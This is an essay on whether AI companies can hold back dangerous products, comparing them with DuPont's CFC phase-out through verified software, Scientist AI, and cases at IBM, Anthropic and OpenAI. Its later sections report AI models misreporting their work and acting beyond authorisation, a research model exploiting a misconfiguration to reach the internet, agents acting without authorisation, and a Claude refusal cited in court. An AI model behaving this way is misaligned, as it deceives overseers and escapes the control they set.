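Verified software has existed for years, but producing it has taken a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had proved its code matched its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took around 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable methods and tools.

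Each line of code required 23 lines of proof and roughly half a day of an expert's time. Few customers would pay for that, so companies used proof only for software whose failure would be disastrous.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, and that people only have to trust the checker. This makes writing proofs unusually well suited to AI, because the checker will reject any invalid proof a model produces. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann used this argument in December 2025 to predict that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development.

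The evidence from 2025 was more mixed. Jianxing Qin and colleagues asked language models to write new proofs for FSCQ, a file system that people had already verified. The models proved a little over a third of the theorems and did better on those with short proofs. Models have improved a great deal since then. By November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, an Anthropic mathematician was claiming to have used the company's model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Even if that claim is wrong, the person-years spent on seL4 are a poor guide to how much work a similar proof would take now.

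It is hard to estimate what proofs written by a model would cost, since computing time does not convert neatly into an expert's salary. The cost of deciding what to prove has probably fallen much less than the cost of proving it. Someone still has to write the specification, or at least read an AI-written one and judge whether it describes what the customer needs.

### What a proof leaves out

Suppose a bank wants a program that sorts its payments by date, and the specification requires only that the output be in date order. A program that deletes every payment and returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The mistake is much harder to see in a long program than in a short one like this.

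Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples have gaps of this kind. In one, an AI system translates programs from one language to another, and the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. A flaw outside those classes could get through. In another, an AI rewrites old software and infers from the existing code what the software was meant to do. If it mistakes an old bug for part of the design, the proof will guarantee that the new software has the same bug.

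Proofs also rest on assumptions about things outside the program. Klein's team assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips, which the proofs did not cover. Even with a complete model of physics, researchers could not determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that they have to discover by experiment.

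Verified software is the candidate closest to what customers already buy from general-purpose models. Programming is one of the main things they pay for, and a company that buys AI-written code would presumably prefer code with a proof that it meets its specification. But the proof covers only the code, not the model that wrote it. The model would keep its other abilities, including those useful to hackers, so its developer would not have given up anything.

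A developer could instead train a separate system just to write proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one that learns only mathematics and computer science, interacts only with a proof checker, and never learns to talk with people about anything else. This would remove much of the danger but leave some of the risk to computer security, because a failed attempt to prove a program safe often reveals where it is weak, which would help an attacker as much as the owner.

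It is also unclear who would profit. The paper argues that the first users would bear much of the cost of its approach, because once good specifications and methods exist, each new system becomes cheap to verify. It presents this as an advantage, since a lower cost gives companies less reason to skip the work. But competitors could also use any specifications that outsiders can audit. The firm that paid to develop them would be left with its tools and experience, roughly as DuPont would have been left with its factory if it had published its process for HFC-134a.

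### Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposal is an AI that would have broad knowledge but not act on it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the worst dangers come from combining great ability with agency, the capacity to pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. Its training would reward accurate explanation, regardless of what its answers cause people to do. A system that learned from the consequences of its predictions might learn to make them come true, for example by forecasting an election in a way that shifts votes.

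They propose using it to help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, to help researchers build more capable AI safely, and to check the actions of AI agents that other companies have built. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the checking role. Before an agent carries out an action such as installing a software update, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. The deployment software can then block the action if its risk is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory further and derives a bound on the risk, subject to assumptions about how developers train the predictor.

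A predictor that worked as designed could replace a general-purpose model for customers who want answers, but it would be less useful to customers who want a job done. Anthropic sells coding agents and an agent for office work, and a customer who pays for software that writes and installs an update needs more than the probability that the update works.

If Scientist AI were used to check other companies' agents, it would resemble the sulphur scrubbers on American power plants. It may be worth having, but a scrubber adds a cost to the hazardous product without replacing it, so the scrubber's maker profits only while that product keeps selling.

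Removing agency also does not prevent misuse. An accurate predictor that understands biology would give accurate answers to someone planning to cause harm, unless something stopped it. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system check answers and withhold those that break ethical guidelines. This filter could work well, but the underlying system would still be able to produce harmful answers. A determined user could also ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, and ask again, which would restore much of the agency that the design removes.

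### A substitute that no company owns

Bengio is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. It has also announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia (LawZero, 2026). In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments added 300 million Canadian dollars (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

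LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, though most of its known funding now comes from two governments. Because LawZero is a non-profit, no AI developer would earn the profits if Scientist AI succeeded. If the strong claim is right, Scientist AI cannot make any developer's restraint last.

Scientist AI could still matter, as Greenpeace's hydrocarbon refrigerator did in Germany. If it worked, governments could also cite it against a company's claim that no safer design existed.

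LawZero's greater difficulty is keeping up. Its grant of 300 million Canadian dollars is worth about 220 million US dollars. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the grant would cover less than five days of that spending. Much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, and a small laboratory can sometimes do a great deal with a good idea. Even so, an organisation of this size will struggle to build a predictor that understands the world well enough to judge the plans of the most capable agents.

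| Candidate | Does it do work that customers now buy from general-purpose models? | Does it lack the hazard by construction? | Who would profit? | How well does it perform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic's drug-design engine | Hardly; the work is mostly new | It cannot hack or deceive, but could help design toxic molecules | Isomorphic and its investors, including Alphabet; drug makers | Very well in its field, by its own tests |
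| Microsoft's medical system | Yes | No; it ran on a general-purpose model | Microsoft and the supplier of the model | Very well on published puzzle cases |
| Verified software | Yes, for some programming | Only for the flaws that the specification covers | Unclear; rivals could reuse the specifications | Well for small, clearly defined tasks |
| Scientist AI | Yes for answers, no for actions | It should lack goals, but not dangerous knowledge | No AI developer | Unknown; first products due in 2027 |

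### How much revenue is at stake

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company would have remained a very large chemical producer even if the substitutes had failed completely.

Anthropic's position is the reverse, because nearly all its revenue depends on one family of general-purpose models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that most of the money comes from businesses that pay for the models by the amount of text they process, and that some also comes from subscriptions. The company filed papers in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. The 2026 figure is probably unaudited, since American rules require an audit of the yearly accounts in such a filing but not of the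 half-year ones. OpenAI similarly depends on ChatGPT and on access to the models behind it. Its revenue figures come from executives and press reports and are also unaudited.

Narrow AI products are far from replacing the revenue of general-purpose AI. For example, the $45 million that Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic on signing equals half a day's revenue for Anthropic, which took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026.

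A developer might, however, withhold only one dangerous ability, as detergent makers replaced one ingredient. If that ability had accounted for 5% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, a figure invented for illustration, losing it would have cost about $810 million in revenue. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million, or an operating profit of $1.62 billion on an adjusted basis that leaves out some costs. If its expenses had stayed the same, the lost revenue would have more than doubled the loss or halved the adjusted profit.

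Anthropic's expenses might well have stayed the same, because it has promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing with six partners over a decade, and much of this is due whether or not it uses the capacity. DuPont was not tied to its CFC plants in this way. But Anthropic has been growing so fast that it could probably sell the spare capacity to other customers, which would make the loss much smaller.

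A safer product for customers also would not replace an ability that Anthropic would use itself and does not need to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Many researchers consider using AI to improve its successors one of the most dangerous uses of the technology.

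Alphabet and Microsoft look more like DuPont, as each has large older businesses that do not depend on selling general-purpose models. If restraint is easier for firms that depend less on the product, they should find it easier than Anthropic or OpenAI. But they also profit when others sell these models. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google and $44.9 billion from Microsoft.

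### Whether general models will absorb the narrow markets

This argument assumes that narrow products can survive beside general ones, and there is a good case that they can't. Blue J, a Canadian company, began in 2015 with software that predicted the answers to tax questions. In 2023 it relaunched its product using OpenAI's language model, and U of T News' *U of T startup Blue J Legal raises $167 million* reports that investors later valued the company at more than US$300 million. Blue J still serves a narrow market, but its product now runs on a general model. MAI-DxO has used general models from the start.

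The economics favour general models over specialist ones. A general model spreads its development cost over millions of customers, and each new version may improve a tax product, a legal product and a medical product at once, while a specialist firm has to pay for its own improvements. Large companies are also already buying general models. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports the company's statement that more than half of the Fortune 500 had each spent at least $100,000 with it in the twelve months to September 2026. A specialist firm would have to persuade a bank or hospital group with such a contract to buy a second product.

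The usual reply is that buyers in law, medicine and engineering will pay extra for assurance because they answer for mistakes. In 2025 the Berlin company Xayn raised about €80.7 million to develop Noxtua, an AI system for lawyers. The German legal publisher C.H. Beck was the lead investor, and the German law firm CMS also invested. According to Tech.eu's *Xayn secures €80M to build Europe’s privacy-first legal AI, backed by C.H.Beck* (2025), Noxtua supports its answers with precise references by drawing on more than 55 million of C.H. Beck's documents, which competitors cannot use. In engineering, the British company PhysicsX raised $300 million in June 2026, at a valuation of about $2.4 billion, for models that help design parts such as those in jet engines (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building AI for Manufacturing*, 2026).

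These investments are better evidence of what investors expect than of what customers have paid. They still suggest that a specialist can own something valuable that a general model lacks. In Noxtua's case this is the documents, which a general model could use equally well if the publisher licensed them.

The assurance customers in regulated fields want would also not make AI safer for everyone else. A lawyer needs to know that a citation is real and that a client's papers stay private, but she has no particular reason to care whether the model behind the product could help a stranger attack a power station. Such customers would pay for a model without that hazard only if a regulator, an insurer or a court held them responsible for it.

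Firms like Blue J could still make such a rule easier to introduce. Like the detergent makers, they buy their main ingredient, in their case an AI model, from a supplier, and Blue J has rebuilt its product around a new model once. If a safer model came close enough in quality, these firms could switch to it, and the supplier of the old model would have the strongest reason to oppose the rule.

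## What AI firms have done when restraint cost them business

No AI developer yet sells a safer product that could replace its general-purpose models. If the strong claim is right, an AI company that turns away business on safety grounds should therefore eventually take it back. Companies have turned business away several times since 2020, with mixed results. IBM returned to a technology it had renounced, while Amazon and Microsoft kept narrower promises made the same month. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development, but two days later it refused to drop two limits on military use, and it was still defending them in court almost nine months after that.

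### Facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called it the boldest move yet by a large technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Amazon then barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a national law governing its use.

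None of the three had a safer way of identifying suspects to sell to the police instead. But they had little to lose, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020). Nick Ingelbrecht of the research firm Gartner told CNN that they were innovators but "not very significant players" in this market, which had more than 80 vendors. Japan's NEC, Germany's Cognitec and America's Clearview AI all said they would go on supplying the police. Clearview had already given more than 600 law enforcement agencies access to a database of 3 billion images scraped from the internet. Police forces could still buy almost everything they could before, so leakage was close to complete.

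Later in 2020 IBM also asked the American government to control exports of facial-recognition technology. It singled out "one-to-many" matching, which compares one face with a database of faces, as the kind most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

IBM then signed a contract to supply one-to-many matching. On 28 June 2023 the British interior ministry, the Home Office (2023), awarded IBM's British subsidiary £54.7 million over up to eight years to run the ministry's biometric matching platform. The early stages mostly concern fingerprints, the third adds face matching for immigration, and the fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement". Applications closed on 25 May 2022, so IBM was probably interested in the work less than two years after Krishna's letter.

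In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM told Wilding that the contract was consistent with its promise. A spokesman said the platform cannot take in video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. This defence has some merit, since comparing a suspect's photograph with stored ones is different from scanning everyone on a street. But Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* points out that IBM had never defined "general purpose". DuPont left itself similar room in the 1970s when it promised to act on "reputable evidence" without saying who would judge it.

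If IBM did break its promise, it behaved as the strong claim predicts. It had no substitute, stayed away for about three years, and came back when a large contract became available.

Amazon and Microsoft are harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and in 2023 a spokeswoman told Wilding that the police still could not use Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations. Microsoft still prohibited state and local police in the United States from using its facial recognition. Congress had not passed the national law that both companies wanted, and their competitors were free to sell to the police. Both companies had stayed out of this market for three years without a substitute or a binding rule.

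Two points limit what this example proves against the strong claim. Amazon and Microsoft gave up one group of customers and could go on selling the same software to everyone else, which is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a business. The sales they gave up were also probably trivial to them, whereas Ingelbrecht described facial recognition as the "bread and butter" of the specialist vendors. But even a small profit is a reason to resume those sales, and the fear of bad publicity probably outweighed it. When IBM signed its British contract, Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused it of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd".

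### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger promise in September 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy described levels of AI ability and the precautions each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its AI reached a new level without adequate precautions.

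Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

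Some conditional promises remain in an appendix, for models able to do something like two years' worth of recent AI progress in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay as needed to show that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. It promises no delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the case where leakage would be worst. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has the appendix.

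Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and sees it mainly as correcting design flaws. Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He objects to a unilateral pause on grounds of evidence and cost.

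In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". He thinks a company that stopped work there would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm, and that governments would be unlikely to follow its example.

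Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would protect its most capable models from theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the level of ability that called for this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

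Karnofsky acknowledges that many people wanted a binding promise because they expect companies to do the wrong thing when it matters. He replies that the technology changes quickly and that a rigid promise can force a company into a costly action that does little for safety. He may be right about safety, but a promise does not do much to make restraint last if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic had reserved the right from the beginning to revise its policy.

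The rewrite is weaker evidence for the strong claim than it first appears. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and others rush ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up a promise it had never had to keep, and no competitor had gained business because of that promise. Karnofsky also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. That precaution was added to a product that stayed on sale, which costs a company much less than withdrawing the product.

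### The dispute with the Pentagon

On 26 February 2026, two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted its AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would not lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

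Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that the law had not caught up with surveillance by AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He opposed autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

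He also wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He did not mention who supplied those companies afterwards.

The department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a "supply chain risk" and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A few hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. On 3 March the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain.

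OpenAI denied that it had simply signed what Anthropic refused. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI planned to enforce them by running the models only in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff involved. However, the contract allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy required human control, and it tied limits on surveillance to existing law, which Amodei complained allowed too much.

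On 2 March OpenAI published extra wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys, which addressed one of the gaps Amodei had described four days earlier. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, but Anthropic's refusal may have helped it get a stricter contract. If OpenAI's limits work as it claims, Anthropic lost revenue to a competitor but the hazard did not move with it. Otherwise the hazard moved too, as in ordinary leakage.

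Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under one of the two laws the department had used and called the department's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the second covers "any person". The majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the ban.

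The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The government also said that Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a violation of its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government's claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

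Under this ruling, a supplier with no hostile intent can be a security risk because its product might refuse a task during an operation. An AI company with government customers therefore risks losing more than the sale it turns down. DuPont never faced this risk, because the customers who worried about losing its CFCs had no power to punish it.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

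Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has tested the figure, and a company in litigation has reason to make its losses look large. Despite the dispute, investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public on 19 November.

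Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence from AI against the strong claim. Anthropic had no safer product to sell to the Pentagon, and no rule limited its rivals. A competitor took the work within hours. Anthropic could presumably have won back at least some of the business by accepting the department's terms, but it still refused. However, the refusal has lasted almost nine months, while a proper refutation would need years, and Anthropic might give in if it suffers a lasting defeat in court.

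The case better fits the revised claim drawn from the detergent industry, that a company can hold back if it keeps its customers after removing the hazardous part. Anthropic withheld two uses of a product it kept selling to thousands of other businesses. It did not have to develop a separate model or give up an ability that its other customers wanted.

### A model that OpenAI held back for seven weeks

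In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, after the update failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at telling users what work it had done or at "staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it did things users had not permitted.

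OpenAI still had the existing Astra to sell. An older or smaller general-purpose model does the same job somewhat less well, and its maker keeps the profits, so it meets most of the requirements for a substitute. But it is the same kind of system, so it is not free of the hazard. Whether it is any safer depends on how the hazard grows with ability.

Some hazards add up with use, as ozone loss does with each tonne of gas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000 and a weaker one in one out of 2,000. If customers give both the same amount of work, the weaker model causes half as many incidents. If it also costs much less and customers therefore give it five times as many tasks, it causes two and a half times as many incidents as the strong model. HCFC-22 largely avoided this problem, because customers would have had to use about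 20 times as much of it as of CFC-12 to do the same damage.

Other hazards depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that clearly falls short of this threshold is a safer substitute as far as these weapons are concerned, however many people use it. But it is a temporary substitute if the company plans to release a stronger model soon or a competitor already sells one.

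OpenAI objected to how GPT-6.1 behaved, not to how capable it was. A weaker model can also exceed its instructions or misreport its work, so using a smaller one would not by itself have solved the problem. A less skilled model would do less damage when it overstepped, but it might make more mistakes.

OpenAI filled the gap with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

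The cancellation therefore resembles a manufacturer's delay of a faulty product more than DuPont's withdrawal from CFCs. OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales of a better model and kept the market. It could wait because customers had something to buy in the meantime and it could hope to correct the fault. Neither reason would apply to an ability that is dangerous even when the model works as intended.

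### The September training pause

OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after a research model exploited a configuration mistake to get limited access to the internet. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company resumed on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access for this training. At about that time, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

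A company that pauses training loses little revenue at first, because customers buy models it has already trained. It loses business later if competitors release their next models sooner. The pause also takes the newest models away from the company's own researchers for a while, and OpenAI also paused internal use. Investors are unlikely to notice a gap of a few weeks, but the cost would grow quickly over several months.

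The pause also had a narrower purpose than restraint usually has. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own security, and it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. It had reason to stop until it had fixed the fault, whatever its competitors did. American detergent makers had similarly suspended their use of enzymes after workers fell ill.

| Firm and date | What it held back | What it sold instead | Did a rule bind rivals? | Who took the business | How long it lasted |
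|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 2020 | General-purpose facial recognition | No substitute | No national law in the US | NEC, Clearview AI, Cognitec and others already led the police market | About three years, until the 2023 Home Office contract; IBM denies that it broke its promise |
| Amazon and Microsoft, June 2020 | Facial recognition for US police | The same software to other customers | No national law in the US | The same vendors | Still in force in 2023 |
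| Anthropic, September 2023 | Nothing yet; it promised to pause without adequate precautions | All its models | No | Nobody | The promise lasted 29 months |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Sales to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party | The same models to other customers | Unclear | Unclear | Amodei described it as still in force in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | The same models to other customers | No | OpenAI | Almost nine months by 20 November 2026 |
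| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | The existing Astra, then GPT-6.2 | No | Unclear | Seven weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Models already on sale | No | Nobody, as far as is known | Until 1 October 2026 |

### Who asks for rules

DuPont had products to sell in place of CFCs when it asked for a worldwide limit in 1986. Several companies without a substitute have also asked for rules, which suggests that support for rules does not depend on owning one.

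In 2020 IBM called for a national dialogue on whether the police should use facial recognition. Amazon wanted Congress to pass "appropriate rules", and Microsoft wanted a strong national law "grounded in human rights". None of the three owned a substitute, but all had a small stake in the business. The companies with a large stake kept selling, and CNN judged that a proposed federal ban would be a major blow to NEC and Cognitec. The size of the stake therefore predicts the companies' behaviour in this market better than ownership of a substitute does. IBM's later conduct also shows that a company may give up little by making such a request. IBM had asked for export controls on one-to-many matching, then sold such a system to the British government, much as the European oil companies called for a carbon price while selling oil.

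The small-stakes explanation does not fit Anthropic, because nearly all its revenue comes from general-purpose models. It still recommends that third parties govern every frontier developer, decide which of them must make a safety case and judge whether that case is good enough. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation. They share this position even though Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns a large part of a narrow AI business, Isomorphic Labs, and Anthropic has nothing comparable.

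Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also said it would make sense to pace AI development, after incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms. OpenAI has no safer substitute for its general-purpose models either.

The simplest explanation is leakage. A developer that expects to lose customers or influence by slowing down alone has good reason to want everyone to slow down, whether or not it owns a substitute. DuPont also had this reason in 1986, when it feared an American law that would not bind its European rivals. A less flattering possibility is that a company can safely ask for a rule it does not expect to be adopted. Karnofsky writes that it has been apparent for some time that sufficient regulation is unlikely. If Anthropic's other leaders think so too, they risk little by calling for regulation, and we can infer less from their support than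 from DuPont's once treaty negotiations were under way.

### Regulatory capture, and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. People who suspect the leading AI companies of this argue that the companies want rules they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. The leaders would then earn extra profit from the rules, known as a regulatory rent, and the public would get a more concentrated industry with little extra safety.

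The way AI rules have developed gives some support to their suspicion. According to GovAI, voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky writes that this was one of the original aims, because regulators would find it easier to require a practice that major developers had already adopted. A company that helps invent a practice will usually have less to change when the practice becomes law. Its competitors will have to catch up, which raises their costs.

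Anthropic gives part of its reply in the policy itself, where it says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. An exemption for small firms would answer the complaint that the rules keep newcomers out, but not the objection of a similar-sized competitor that has spent less on safety and would have to spend more. However, a rule sincerely meant to improve safety would also make that competitor spend more.

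The form of the rule is a better clue, as it was with the American scrubber law. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry require a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but they leave developers free to choose their methods, much as the Montreal Protocol left the choice of substitute open. They do not require Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's own technique for blocking dangerous requests, although the company includes it in the plans for its models.

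Anthropic also recommends a rule that would hurt its own best product. It thinks every frontier developer with AI that could automate the work of large research teams should have security against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Karnofsky thought a similar standard would have required Anthropic to pause for years. If governments had made it law, the company might have had to hold back its most valuable models, with no substitute to sell. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to propose this.

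These recommendations are limited evidence of restraint. Anthropic states in the same document that it cannot commit to following them on its own, so it has given up nothing by making them. A general pause would also stop its competitors, and a company that feared falling behind might gain from one. Like Yandle's bootleggers, such a company could support the rule without sharing the public's motive.

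OpenAI's conduct in the Pentagon dispute is modest evidence against capture. The government's ban on Anthropic removed a competitor from a market that OpenAI had just entered, yet OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply-chain label and asked for every AI developer to be offered the same contract terms. OpenAI already had its own contract and gave up very little by objecting, but it would have faced more competition if the government had agreed.

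Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was expensive, so it is good evidence that the company will lose money to hold a position. It is less useful as evidence about the rules Anthropic wants for AI in general. For example, a law against assembling bought data into profiles of Americans would bind OpenAI too and remove one obstacle to Anthropic's return to military work, so Amodei's principle and his company's interest both favour it.

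A company's support for a rule would be more convincing if the rule could lose the company business to a competitor. For example, a developer could lobby for a limit that its newest model fails and a rival's passes, or keep supporting a law that has delayed one of its own releases. The AI companies have not yet faced a test like the one DuPont failed in 1990, when it argued against an early ban on HCFCs before its HFCs were available in volume.
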